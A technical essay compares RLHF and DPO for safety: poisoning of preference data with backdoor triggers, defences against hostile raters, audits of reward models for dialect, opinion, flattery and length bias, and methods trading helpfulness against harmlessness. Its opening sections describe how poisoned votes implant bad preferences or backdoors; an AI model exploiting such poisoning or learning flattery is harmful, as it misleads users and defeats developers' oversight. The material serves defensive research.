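Poisoned examples made up 10% of the 2,000 in these experiments, a far larger share than one user of a popular product would supply. Hillel and colleagues respond by citing other recent findings that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. If that is right, a couple of hundred votes could also be a problem in a much larger dataset. The paper's title refers to RLHF, but they did not test PPO with a separate reward model, so the experiments can't show whether RLHF, as defined here, would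 have resisted the poisoning. Honest users can also cause problems by voting for flattery, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

### Defences against bad feedback

Automatic filters have so far done badly at finding poisoned preference pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several that work on image classifiers, including methods based on unusual internal representations or gradients, and none separated the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones, while removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the influential poisoned pairs but missed the randomly chosen ones.

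A reward model trained on the poisoned pairs learns the bad preferences too. A team could test it on risky prompts before running PPO, but would miss a backdoor unless a tester happened to include the trigger. A reward model trained on a small, trusted dataset is more useful, because the team can compare its scores with the raters' choices and send the disagreements to a person. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a clean reward model to measure the damage, and its assessments were consistent with GPT-4's. A DPO team can train one for the same purpose without using it to optimise the policy.

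Checks on the raters come earlier and cost less. The team can include pairs on which experts already agree, give some pairs to several people, and look closely at anyone whose choices differ from the rest. That person may have relevant expertise, such as a toxicologist, so it makes sense to review the disputed pairs before removing the rater. The clustering procedure of Chakraborty and colleagues might help, since it can group raters who make similar choices and show what they reward. With only two clusters, though, it would be unlikely to isolate a handful of hostile accounts.

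Noise-robust losses accept that some labels are wrong and correct for them on average. Nika and colleagues point to versions for both methods, published in 2024 by Debmalya Mandal's team for RLHF and Sayak Ray Chowdhury's for DPO. The basic idea is simple. If a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped at random, a true preference probability $p$ shows up in the data as $q=(1-e)p+e(1-p)$, and the team can solve for

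$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

In the cleaning example, $q$ is 0.69. A team that assumed 10% of labels were flipped would correct it to 0.74, and the policy would give C 89% of the time instead of 83%. This is an improvement if 10% of the labels really are mistakes. But if the disagreement comes from the toxicologists, the correction treats their expertise as noise and pushes the model further towards the majority. The formula also assumes random errors, which a competent attacker would avoid.

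A team can limit any one user's weight without deciding who is right. It can cap the number of pairs from each account, or divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs its rater supplied. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned examples in a dataset like that of Hillel and colleagues. The cap gives little protection where accounts are free and anonymous, so it works better with paid annotators, whose identity the vendor knows, than with the public. RLHF can apply these limits before training the reward model, and DPO can apply them directly in its loss.

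The team can also stop people from voting on answers to their own prompts. In the experiments of Hillel and colleagues, the user controlled both the prompt and the vote, and Pathmanathan and colleagues stress the need to check prompts for tampering. Lambert mentions that separating the two roles might also reduce flattery, an idea he credits to John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO. The separation is hard to maintain in long conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous answer, and Lambert notes that a different person can't practically step in to rate every turn. The team would have to give up some of its most realistic data, or keep those conversations and have someone read them before training.

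## Inspecting what the model is being taught to value

After the team has decided whose preference pairs to keep, it still doesn't know what those pairs will teach the model, because they don't record the raters' reasons. Reading the pairs one at a time rarely makes this clear, since two answers usually differ in many ways at once. But training a reward model turns the raters' choices into a scoring rule that developers can run experiments on.

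Nathan Lambert argued for inspecting reward models in *Why reward models are key for alignment* (Interconnects, 2024). A reward model scores any text directly, so testing it doesn't require carefully worded prompts or reading through pages of generated answers. Lambert proposed fixed sets of comparisons that test for bias or particular viewpoints, and noted that developers can test almost anything with synthetic text. He complained that most developers treated the reward model as a by-product and ignored what they could learn from it. The audit argument for RLHF is that such tests can catch undesirable preferences in the reward model before the policy learns them.

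### How a matched-pair audit works

Suppose the team suspects that its raters prefer confident answers even when the confidence isn't justified. It writes 200 pairs of answers about cleaning products, pesticides and medicines. Both answers in a pair give the same facts, but one states them confidently and the other expresses appropriate doubt. The team scores every answer with the reward model, then subtracts the cautious answer's score from the confident answer's score in each pair.

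A single gap means little because the two versions will also differ in rhythm and word choice, so the average over many pairs is more informative. If the average gap is 0.30 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error with 200 pairs is $1.5/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.11, so the bias towards confidence is probably real. With 20 pairs the standard error would be 0.34, and the team couldn't tell the bias from chance. Researchers often report the average gap divided by the standard deviation, an effect size known as Cohen's d, which here is 0.2. This lets them compare reward models that score on different scales.

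Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.30 means that 57% of raters would pick the confident version. The optimal policy multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, which is $e^3$, or about 20, when beta is 0.1. A small preference in the reward model can therefore become a strong one in the policy, so a team should judge a gap by the beta it plans to use.

If the gap is too large, the team can collect more pairs in which the cautious answer is better, correct labels that experts think are wrong, or subtract a penalty for unwarranted confidence from the score. It then repeats the audit on the same 200 pairs. Writing versions that differ in only one trait is hard. For example, removing expressions of doubt also shortens an answer, so the team needs a control set of pairs that differ in length but not in confidence.

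### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest published example of such an audit. The researchers tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. They started with RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Removing the programming questions left 1,843 items, almost all in what they call White Mainstream English. They then rewrote every prompt and answer in African American Language, using rules its speakers had checked, first changing the grammar and then the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

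All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in the rewritten version. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, or roughly 74 of the 1,843 items, and by 7 points at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Some of the errors concerned safety. One model scored a refusal highest when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the question lacked the "is" and the possessive ending, it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

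Mire and colleagues also found that every model gave the mainstream version of an answer a higher raw score, on average, than the African American Language version. The effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, several times the size of the confidence bias in the example above. This held even when the user's prompt was in African American Language, so training on these scores would discourage a model from replying in the user's variety. It is less clear that this is a fault, because a study they cite found that speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

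However, the people who checked the spelling rules rated the rewritten text only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might give any awkward text a lower score. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, the bias mostly disappeared. Nine models gave higher average scores to African American Language, six to mainstream English, and two showed no significant difference. But these texts were mainly social media posts with no prompt, which is not what reward models learn to score. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general bias against the dialect, though the accuracy result also relies on the rewritten text.

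### Opinions and stereotypes

An audit can also start from opinion surveys. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans and had seven open reward models score every answer option. For each question, the formula

$$P(\text{option } c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

turns the scores into a distribution that one can compare with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The alignment measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

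Overall agreement with people's opinions varied mainly by reward model. On PRISM, a dataset with raters from many countries, the models' alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the order of groups, from most to least closely matched, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The seven models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and matched those of some religious groups and people at the political extremes less closely.

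In RLHF with a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap between answers determines how far the policy moves, so two reward models that rank answers identically can train different policies. Elle is therefore wrong to argue that only the ranking matters in this case. Small gaps can also make the overall alignment figures misleading, because a reward model that barely distinguishes the options will produce a nearly even spread, which can look like a good match for a divided public. We also can't tell from the result who the raters were. Much of what a reward model encodes comes from pretraining, so it could end up close to Southern opinion without any Southern raters.

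The seven reward models handled stereotypes differently. One test describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown". Two models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to score the stereotyped option highest, while two others favoured "unknown" even when the text went on to answer the question. Beaver never favoured "unknown", even though it came out of a project on safe RLHF, so a team that borrows a reward model shouldn't rely on its stated purpose.

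Elle also tried to shift the scores by adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt. The effects were tiny, and the unprompted models mostly matched the target groups better than the prompted ones did, so a team that finds such a bias will probably have to change the data or retrain. Most of the results date from the third quarter of 2024, so the models are now old and the method will stay useful longer than the rankings.

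### Flattery and length

A test for flattery needs a slightly different design because it has to measure whether the user's opinion changes the score. For example, a question might ask about adding vinegar to bleach, which releases chlorine gas. One answer says this is dangerous and the other says it is fine. The team scores both answers after a neutral version of the question, then again after a version in which the user claims to have done it safely for years.

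The team should compare the gap between the correct and flattering answers' scores under each prompt, rather than one answer's raw scores across prompts, because pairwise training doesn't fix the level of the scores on each prompt. If the correct answer leads by 1.5 after the neutral question and by only 0.4 after the one that includes the user's opinion, the opinion has reduced its lead by 1.1. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this, because the correct answer still scores higher both times. But with a beta of 0.5, a shift of 1.1 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about nine, assuming that the reference model treats the two prompts alike.

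To test for length bias, the team can pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and check whether the score rises. There is good reason to expect it to. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets and found features resembling length among the raters' preferences unless the analysis controlled for word count. With length held constant, it found other preferences that could encourage a model to be overconfident or ingratiating. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected to capture a range of values, answers that were optimistic and left out criticism won 12 points more often. Preferences vary between datasets, however. PRISM's raters marked down answers that asserted definite opinions, so a team can't assume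 that an audit of somebody else's reward model applies to its own.

### The same audit on a DPO model

A DPO team can score the same matched pairs with the implicit reward, using log probabilities from the trained policy and the reference model. With a beta of 0.1, the calculation for one pair might look like this:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the policy | −42.0 | −40.0 |
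| Log probability under the reference model | −45.0 | −41.5 |
| Difference | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The gap is 0.15, which the logistic function converts to a predicted 54% preference for the first answer. As before, the rest of the audit consists of averaging the gaps over many pairs and comparing the average with its standard error.

An auditor needs the reference model as well as the policy to tell which answer training favoured. In this example, the reference model was 33 times more likely to produce the second answer than the first, and training reduced that ratio by a factor of 4.5, to about 7.4. Training therefore favoured the first answer, but an auditor who looked only at the policy would conclude the opposite, because the policy is still more likely to produce the second. The reference model matters a great deal in a dialect audit because most language models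 assign a lower probability to spelling they have seldom encountered, and subtracting the reference model's log probability removes that effect.

Lambert's Interconnects essay lists a more tedious implementation and the need for a reference model as practical drawbacks of DPO. A team that trains its own model can keep the reference checkpoint, but an outsider who downloads a DPO model needs to know exactly which earlier model it started from. The log-ratio method still works on published models. Mire and colleagues used it to score the DPO models among their 17. Three have DPO in their names, and their accuracy fell by 1, 2 and 5 percentage points on the rewritten text, against an average of 4 for all 17. The model that favoured the answer with the PIN was one of these three.

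The effect of length is harder to audit with an implicit reward. The reward sums log ratios over every token, so each added sentence contributes to the total. Padding lowers the reward if training has made most text less probable, and raises it if training has made most text more probable. The team would have to find out which applies before interpreting a reward gap between a long answer and a short one.

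A team can audit DPO's implicit reward only after training starts, because until then it is zero for every answer. The usual complaint is that this is too late, since with RLHF the team can correct the reward model before running PPO. The delay is a real disadvantage only if the DPO run is expensive or a deadline tempts the team to release the model anyway. DPO and reward model training both pass through the same preference pairs with the same form of loss, and after a DPO audit the team can still fix the data and train again before anyone outside uses the model.

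A gap between a reward model's scores for two answers predicts, perhaps wrongly, how PPO will change the policy, whereas a gap between DPO's implicit rewards measures how training has already changed the odds between those answers. An RLHF team can take the same measurement after PPO, because it also has a policy and a reference model. It would then know both what the reward model favoured and how much of that preference the policy had learned.

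### How accurately implicit rewards judge new answers

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalize to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function. Their early results suggested little difference. Later researchers trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on the same preference pairs, then counted how often each gave the preferred answer the higher score on pairs it hadn't seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

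Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit rewards using three open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on that dataset and five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

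That difference affected the resulting models. Lin and colleagues also used each kind of reward to choose between new answers during further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B. After ordinary DPO, the model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. The comparison measured how well the models followed instructions, not whether they were safe.

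In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) refuted one popular explanation, that a DPO model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. They used a puzzle in which the goal is to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. A DPO-trained model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model, but it couldn't produce a single correct route.

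Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. An explicit reward model computes its score from $h$, the network's internal representation of the whole answer. If only the final scoring layer learns, then one training step on a pair with preferred answer A and rejected answer B changes the score of any new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,A} - h_{x,B}\rangle$$

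This is positive when the new answer's representation resembles A's more than B's. Such representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of A gains too. For an implicit reward, the corresponding expression compares the two answers token by token, with a weight that is positive when the tokens match and often negative when they are different words that could fill the same place. The weight can be negative because the possible next words share a fixed total of probability, so making "dangerous" more likely leaves less for "hazardous".

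To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to favour four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, so they almost always reversed the preference they had been trained on. In the cleaning question, training against one set of instructions for making a gas could, in the worst case, lead an implicit reward model to favour the same instructions in other words.

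The effect was milder on realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the general chat dataset UltraFeedback.

| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows the opposite result, and Razin and colleagues don't claim to know why. Their results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues on new pairs from the training dataset, where one study finds a gap of about ten points and the other finds none. Differences in models and training settings could easily explain this. The safest reading is that explicit rewards work better when the same content is reworded, but neither kind has a general advantage on new subjects.

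An inaccurate implicit reward can still be useful to an auditor. If a DPO model gives a dangerous paraphrase a high implicit reward, training has made that paraphrase more likely than it was under the reference model, which is what the team needs to know. The inaccuracy does matter if the team uses the score to judge answers, for instance when filtering new data. It also means that a DPO audit needs to test several wordings of every answer, because a good result on one wording is weak evidence about the others.

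### What a clean audit leaves open

An example in Lambert's Interconnects essay is awkward for his own argument. He used a publicly available reward model to score a sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. The complete text, "I love to walk the dog, what do you like?", scored 1.298, but "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377. Taken literally, these scores imply that 75% of raters would prefer the unfinished version.

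Reward models learn from complete answers, so testing them on fragments is unfair, and Lambert assumed that leading companies had much better reward models. Still, PPO produces unfinished answers when the policy reaches its length limit, and he had learned that teams often penalise these heavily because their scores vary so much. An audit with tidy, well-written pairs doesn't cover unfinished answers or the odd ones that a policy may produce under reward over-optimization.

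A policy can therefore turn out badly even after a clean audit of its reward model. The auditors may have tested the wrong traits, or the reference model may have had a bias that the reward model did not correct. Mire and colleagues warn that preference training can hide racial biases from pretraining without removing them. Conversely, a bias in the reward model may have little effect if the policy seldom produces the kind of answer it applies to. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained a policy on the reward models they audited, so neither study measured how much a biased score affects the policy's answers.

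The DPO audit also has a gap, because it measures answers that the auditor has written and the policy may rarely give. The model that recognised correct routes but could not produce one is an extreme case. Before release, a team using either method has to read what the policy itself writes.

Outsiders often lack access to the reward model. In 2023, Lambert called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models, arguing in Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* that these models filter everything users see. A year later he could find only about ten working reward models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and none came from a leading laboratory. The audit argument for RLHF is strongest for the team that trained the reward model. A regulator or customer who has only the finished policy gains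 nothing from a private reward model, and might learn more from an open DPO model with a published reference checkpoint.

### Auditing the preference pairs themselves

A team can also audit the preference pairs before training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. AI annotators then test the principles, and developers can read them to look for biases. One principle might be "choose the answer that sounds more certain", which a developer could recognise as a problem without writing any matched pairs.

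*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a related method that lets people correct the rules. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many decisions, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The method links each dimension to a direction in the numerical representation of the options. After each choice, people see what the system has inferred about them and can remove or change it. In two preregistered experiments with about 450 participants each, one on moral dilemmas and the other on films, these edits could improve predictions of later choices.

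If this worked for chatbot answers, raters could state that they had chosen an answer for its accuracy and not its length. So far, though, the dimensions have captured only 6% of the variation among language model responses, compared with 14% to 17% among options for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run their human experiments on language model responses.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* gives the most detailed account of real preference data. Movva and colleagues converted each answer in a pair into a numerical summary of its meaning and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks these differences into a few recurring features. It used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any pair. They had a language model describe each feature in words and checked the descriptions on new pairs. Finally, they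 used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred.

A preference dataset can show what raters preferred only on the contrasts it contains. If no pair in the data contrasts a cautious answer with a confident one, the raters could not express a view on caution. A reward model trained on those pairs would still score cautious and confident answers differently, and an auditor might mistake the gap for a human preference. How developers generate the answers largely determines which contrasts appear. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions for starting conversations, but PRISM drew its answers from 21 models and mostly captured differences in style, tone and refusal. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values and captured more differences in content. A team can check which contrasts its answers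 contain before paying for any ratings.

The features achieved about 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. For 60% of sampled pairs, at least one active feature matched the rater's written reason, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers because the numerical summaries probably don't record whether an answer is true. The features also only correlate with raters' choices, and 32 of them would be unlikely to reveal a few hundred poisoned pairs in a large dataset. The trained model still needs its own audit, because inspecting the pairs doesn't show how the model will apply what it learned to new prompts.

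Even so, the method found a safety problem in public preference data. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the strongest preference in that dataset. Visitors often voted for toxic content instead. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so they train one model on contradictory preferences about when to refuse.

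Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find the harmful LMArena examples and relabelled them. The safety score on RewardBench 2, a newer test of how well models rank answers, rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. This fix changes only the labels, so it is as easy for a DPO team as for an RLHF team. Someone must still decide which refusals were right, because a visitor who votes against a refusal may have had a legitimate question.

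## Setting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness

When a rater compares two answers to the cleaning question, a single label must reflect both how useful each answer is to the person who asked and how much harm it could do. A model trained on these labels learns to weigh detail against danger as the raters did. If the team later wants a more cautious model, it has no setting to change and must collect new labels.

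Helpfulness and safety can vary independently. In *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a large safety dataset, a reward model's helpfulness scores showed no significant correlation with the answers' safety labels. Researchers therefore ask raters to judge the two separately. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used in most of the experiments below, each pair of answers has one label for the more helpful answer, another for the safer one, and a yes-or-no safety label for each. A commonly used version has about 27,000 pairs for training and 3,000 for testing.

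### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues, uses these labels to train two scoring models. The reward model learns from the helpfulness labels in the usual way, and the cost model learns from the safety comparisons to give more harmful answers higher scores. A limit on harm also needs a zero point, which comparisons alone can't supply, so the cost model learns from the yes-or-no labels too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) explains that one can treat a "safe" label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. The chance that a rater calls an answer with cost $c$ safe is then $\sigma(-c)$, which is 73% for a cost of −1 and 27% for a cost of 1.

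Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest reward, after the usual KL penalty, whose average cost stays at or below a threshold $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d$$

PPO can't enforce such a limit directly, so Dai and colleagues turn it into a price on harm. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ (lambda), and the objective becomes

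$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-d)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating lambda. PPO improves the policy using the current lambda, with the loss divided by $1+\lambda$ so that a high lambda doesn't make the updates too large. The algorithm then compares a moving average of recent costs with the threshold. Lambda rises if the average is above the threshold, which penalizes harm more heavily, and falls if the average is below it, which gives helpfulness more weight.

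Suppose answers X and Y to the cleaning question both explain which products react, but only X includes the quantities. X has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. Y has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. If an answer's score is its reward minus lambda times its cost, X scores $3-\lambda$ and Y scores $2+\lambda$, so Y scores higher once lambda exceeds 0.5. The table shows the optimal policy when beta is 0.5 and the reference model gives X and Y equally often.

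| Lambda | Score of X | Score of Y | Policy gives X | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12% | −0.76 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.2% | −1.00 |

With a threshold of zero, lambda would settle at 0.5. The policy would then satisfy the constraint even though it gave out the quantities half the time, because each safe answer offsets an unsafe one. To reduce X's share to 5%, the team would have to set the threshold at −0.9, which would raise lambda to about 1.24.

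Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, object to limits on average cost because even a few violations can be serious. Li and colleagues point out that a cost model trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons also tends to underestimate the average, because it spreads its scores symmetrically while true costs often include rare, very harmful outcomes. They tested this in robot simulations, where the true cost is known. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 20, a policy trained against a standard cost model had a true cost of 27. When they changed the loss to push the scores of unsafe outcomes well above zero, the true cost fell to 18.5.

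Li and colleagues also compared ordinary PPO with Safe RLHF on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using the Safe RLHF data and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. PPO on reward alone had a harmlessness win rate of 60.7%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF and 82.1% for their own method. Safe RLHF also did better than PPO on helpfulness, at 79.4% compared with 72.5%. These results support using a separate cost model, but the size of the gap is doubtful. PPO's average reward was 2.78, compared with 4.05 for Safe RLHF, although a policy trained on reward alone should normally earn at least as much reward as one that must also limit its cost. The PPO run may have been poorly tuned, and Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

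### Other ways to adjust one aim

An RLHF team can score helpfulness and safety separately without using an adaptive multiplier. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for answers that the safety model rated as probably unsafe, and the helpfulness score for everything else. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps a cost term but replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

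OpenAI's method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) scores safety with written rules. In a simplified example where the model should refuse a request, a short apology and a statement that it can't help score 7 points. The answer loses a point for each undesirable quality, such as a judgemental tone, and any answer with forbidden content scores 1. The developers turn rules like these into simple propositions about an answer, such as whether it contains judgemental language. They fit a safety score to these propositions and combine it with the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. If the refusals are preachy, the team can increase the deduction for judgemental language without changing the helpfulness model. The team still has to run the reinforcement learning again, but it doesn't need new human comparisons.

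### How safety enters the direct methods

DPO has no obvious place for a multiplier. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) explain in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* that DPO would need preference pairs that reflect the combined score $r-\lambda c$, but raters compare answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. To solve this, Zixuan Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed training a reward model and a cost model, relabeling the pairs by the combined score, and running DPO on the relabeled pairs. This provides the same $\lambda$ as Safe RLHF but requires training both scoring models, which later methods try to avoid.

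SafeDPO uses the yes-or-no safety labels to edit the helpfulness pairs. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the algorithm swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It leaves all other pairs unchanged. In the example, raters looking only at helpfulness would tend to prefer X, but the algorithm would make Y the preferred answer. It then applies the DPO loss with a margin $\Delta$:

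$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)-m\Delta\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers after editing, and $m$ is 1 for a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. SafeDPO needs no reward or cost model. Kim and colleagues prove that its ideal policy never gives an unsafe answer, whatever the margin, as long as the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability on every prompt.

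The margin therefore affects how strongly training pushes the model toward safe answers, but not the balance it aims for. With a beta of 0.1 and SafeDPO's margin of 10, the push stays above half its maximum strength until the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. Margins from 0 to 20 gave a high safety rate, while a margin of 50 made the answers less helpful. To make SafeDPO more permissive, the team has to change which answers count as unsafe and train again. Another drawback is that SafeDPO drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe, so those pairs contribute nothing to training.

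*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), by Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, introduced SACPO, which trains in two stages. The first stage runs DPO on the helpfulness labels. The second runs DPO on the safety labels, with the first-stage model as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of beta. Each stage reweights its own reference model, as in the derivation of DPO, so the effects multiply:

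$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\times e^{-\lambda c/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

In the example with beta at 0.5, the first stage would give X 88% of the time. A second stage with lambda at 1 would reduce that to 12%, the same as Safe RLHF with that lambda. SACPO needs an intermediate language model but no separate reward or cost model. To change the balance, the team repeats only the second stage, but it must choose lambda by hand. Du and colleagues criticise the method because its guarantees depend on choosing the right value.

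Du and colleagues' own method, primal-dual DPO, also begins with a model trained on the helpfulness labels. It uses that model's implicit reward in place of a separate reward model, then learns from the safety comparisons. With a fixed lambda, the original reference model cancels out of the loss, leaving the same loss as in SACPO's second stage with DPO. The new part is the adjustment of lambda. In the theoretical version, people judge whether new answers are safe, and the algorithm raises or lowers lambda accordingly. In the experiments, Du and colleagues either fixed lambda or used an existing cost model in place of the people. Adjusting lambda without new human labels therefore still requires a cost model, though not training a new one.

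*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer. In the example, a penalty of 1 would make X and Y equally good. The paper derives a family of losses for training a model towards the resulting policy and shows that SafeDPO's loss belongs to it. Its preferred loss puts more weight than SafeDPO's on pairs where the policy doesn't yet favour the safe answer strongly enough. In principle, $C$ sets the balance between helpfulness and safety, but large penalties made training unstable, so *BSO* also swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does. The safe answer is then preferred in every mixed pair, and $C$ works mainly as a margin, though it still affects the results when training is limited in length. Of eight values tested between 5 and 50, 30 worked best, and results got worse from 40 upwards.

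| Method | Extra models | What to redo for a different balance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model and cost model | Change the threshold, repeat PPO |
| Rule-based rewards | Helpfulness reward model and a rule-based score | Edit the rules, refit the score, repeat reinforcement learning |
| SafeDPO | None | Change the safety labels, repeat training |
| SACPO | Policy trained for helpfulness | Choose a new lambda, repeat the second stage |
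| Primal-dual DPO, fixed lambda | Policy trained for helpfulness | Choose a new lambda, repeat the second stage |
| Primal-dual DPO, adaptive lambda | The same, plus a cost model or human judgements | Change the threshold, continue training |
| BSO | None | Change the labels or the penalty, repeat training |

### Head-to-head results

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored its answers with a later reward model and cost model from the Safe RLHF project. On their helpfulness scale, the supervised starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on the helpfulness labels scores 10.

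| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10 | 38.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 9.0 | 50.5% |
| DPO on safety labels | 1.0 | 76.8% |
| DPO on safety labels, with a margin of 10 | 3.4 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO, with a margin of 10 | 4.9 | 97.2% |

Deleting the pairs that rewarded unsafe answers helped much less than SafeDPO's full method, which also reverses mixed pairs and adds the margin. Kim and colleagues describe the margin's benefit to other versions of DPO as modest, but it raised the safety rate of DPO trained on safety labels by 17 percentage points. Their main comparison uses the weaker version of DPO on safety labels, without the margin.

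Human raters found SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about equally safe and helpful. Five raters labelled two answers from each model to 100 questions. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, and found about half of each model's answers helpful. The methods differed more on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous. With GPT-5.1 as judge, SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 31, but SafeDPO wholly or partly refused 31 of the harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. SACPO did slightly better than Safe RLHF on both measures. GPT-5.1 judged 86% of its answers to unsafe prompts safe, and it refused 6 harmless prompts.

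Du and colleagues ranked the methods differently. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver-v3, a model released by the Safe RLHF project, beat every direct method they tested, including their own. They used version 1.0 of the project's reward and cost models as judges. When Kim and colleagues used the same judges, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO only 1.3, but the lead disappeared with other judges. Kim and colleagues point out that these judges are nearly the same models that Safe RLHF trains against, so the scores reflect reward over-optimization. Over-optimization can't fully explain Du and colleagues' result, because GPT-4 also ranked Beaver-v3 first in their tests.

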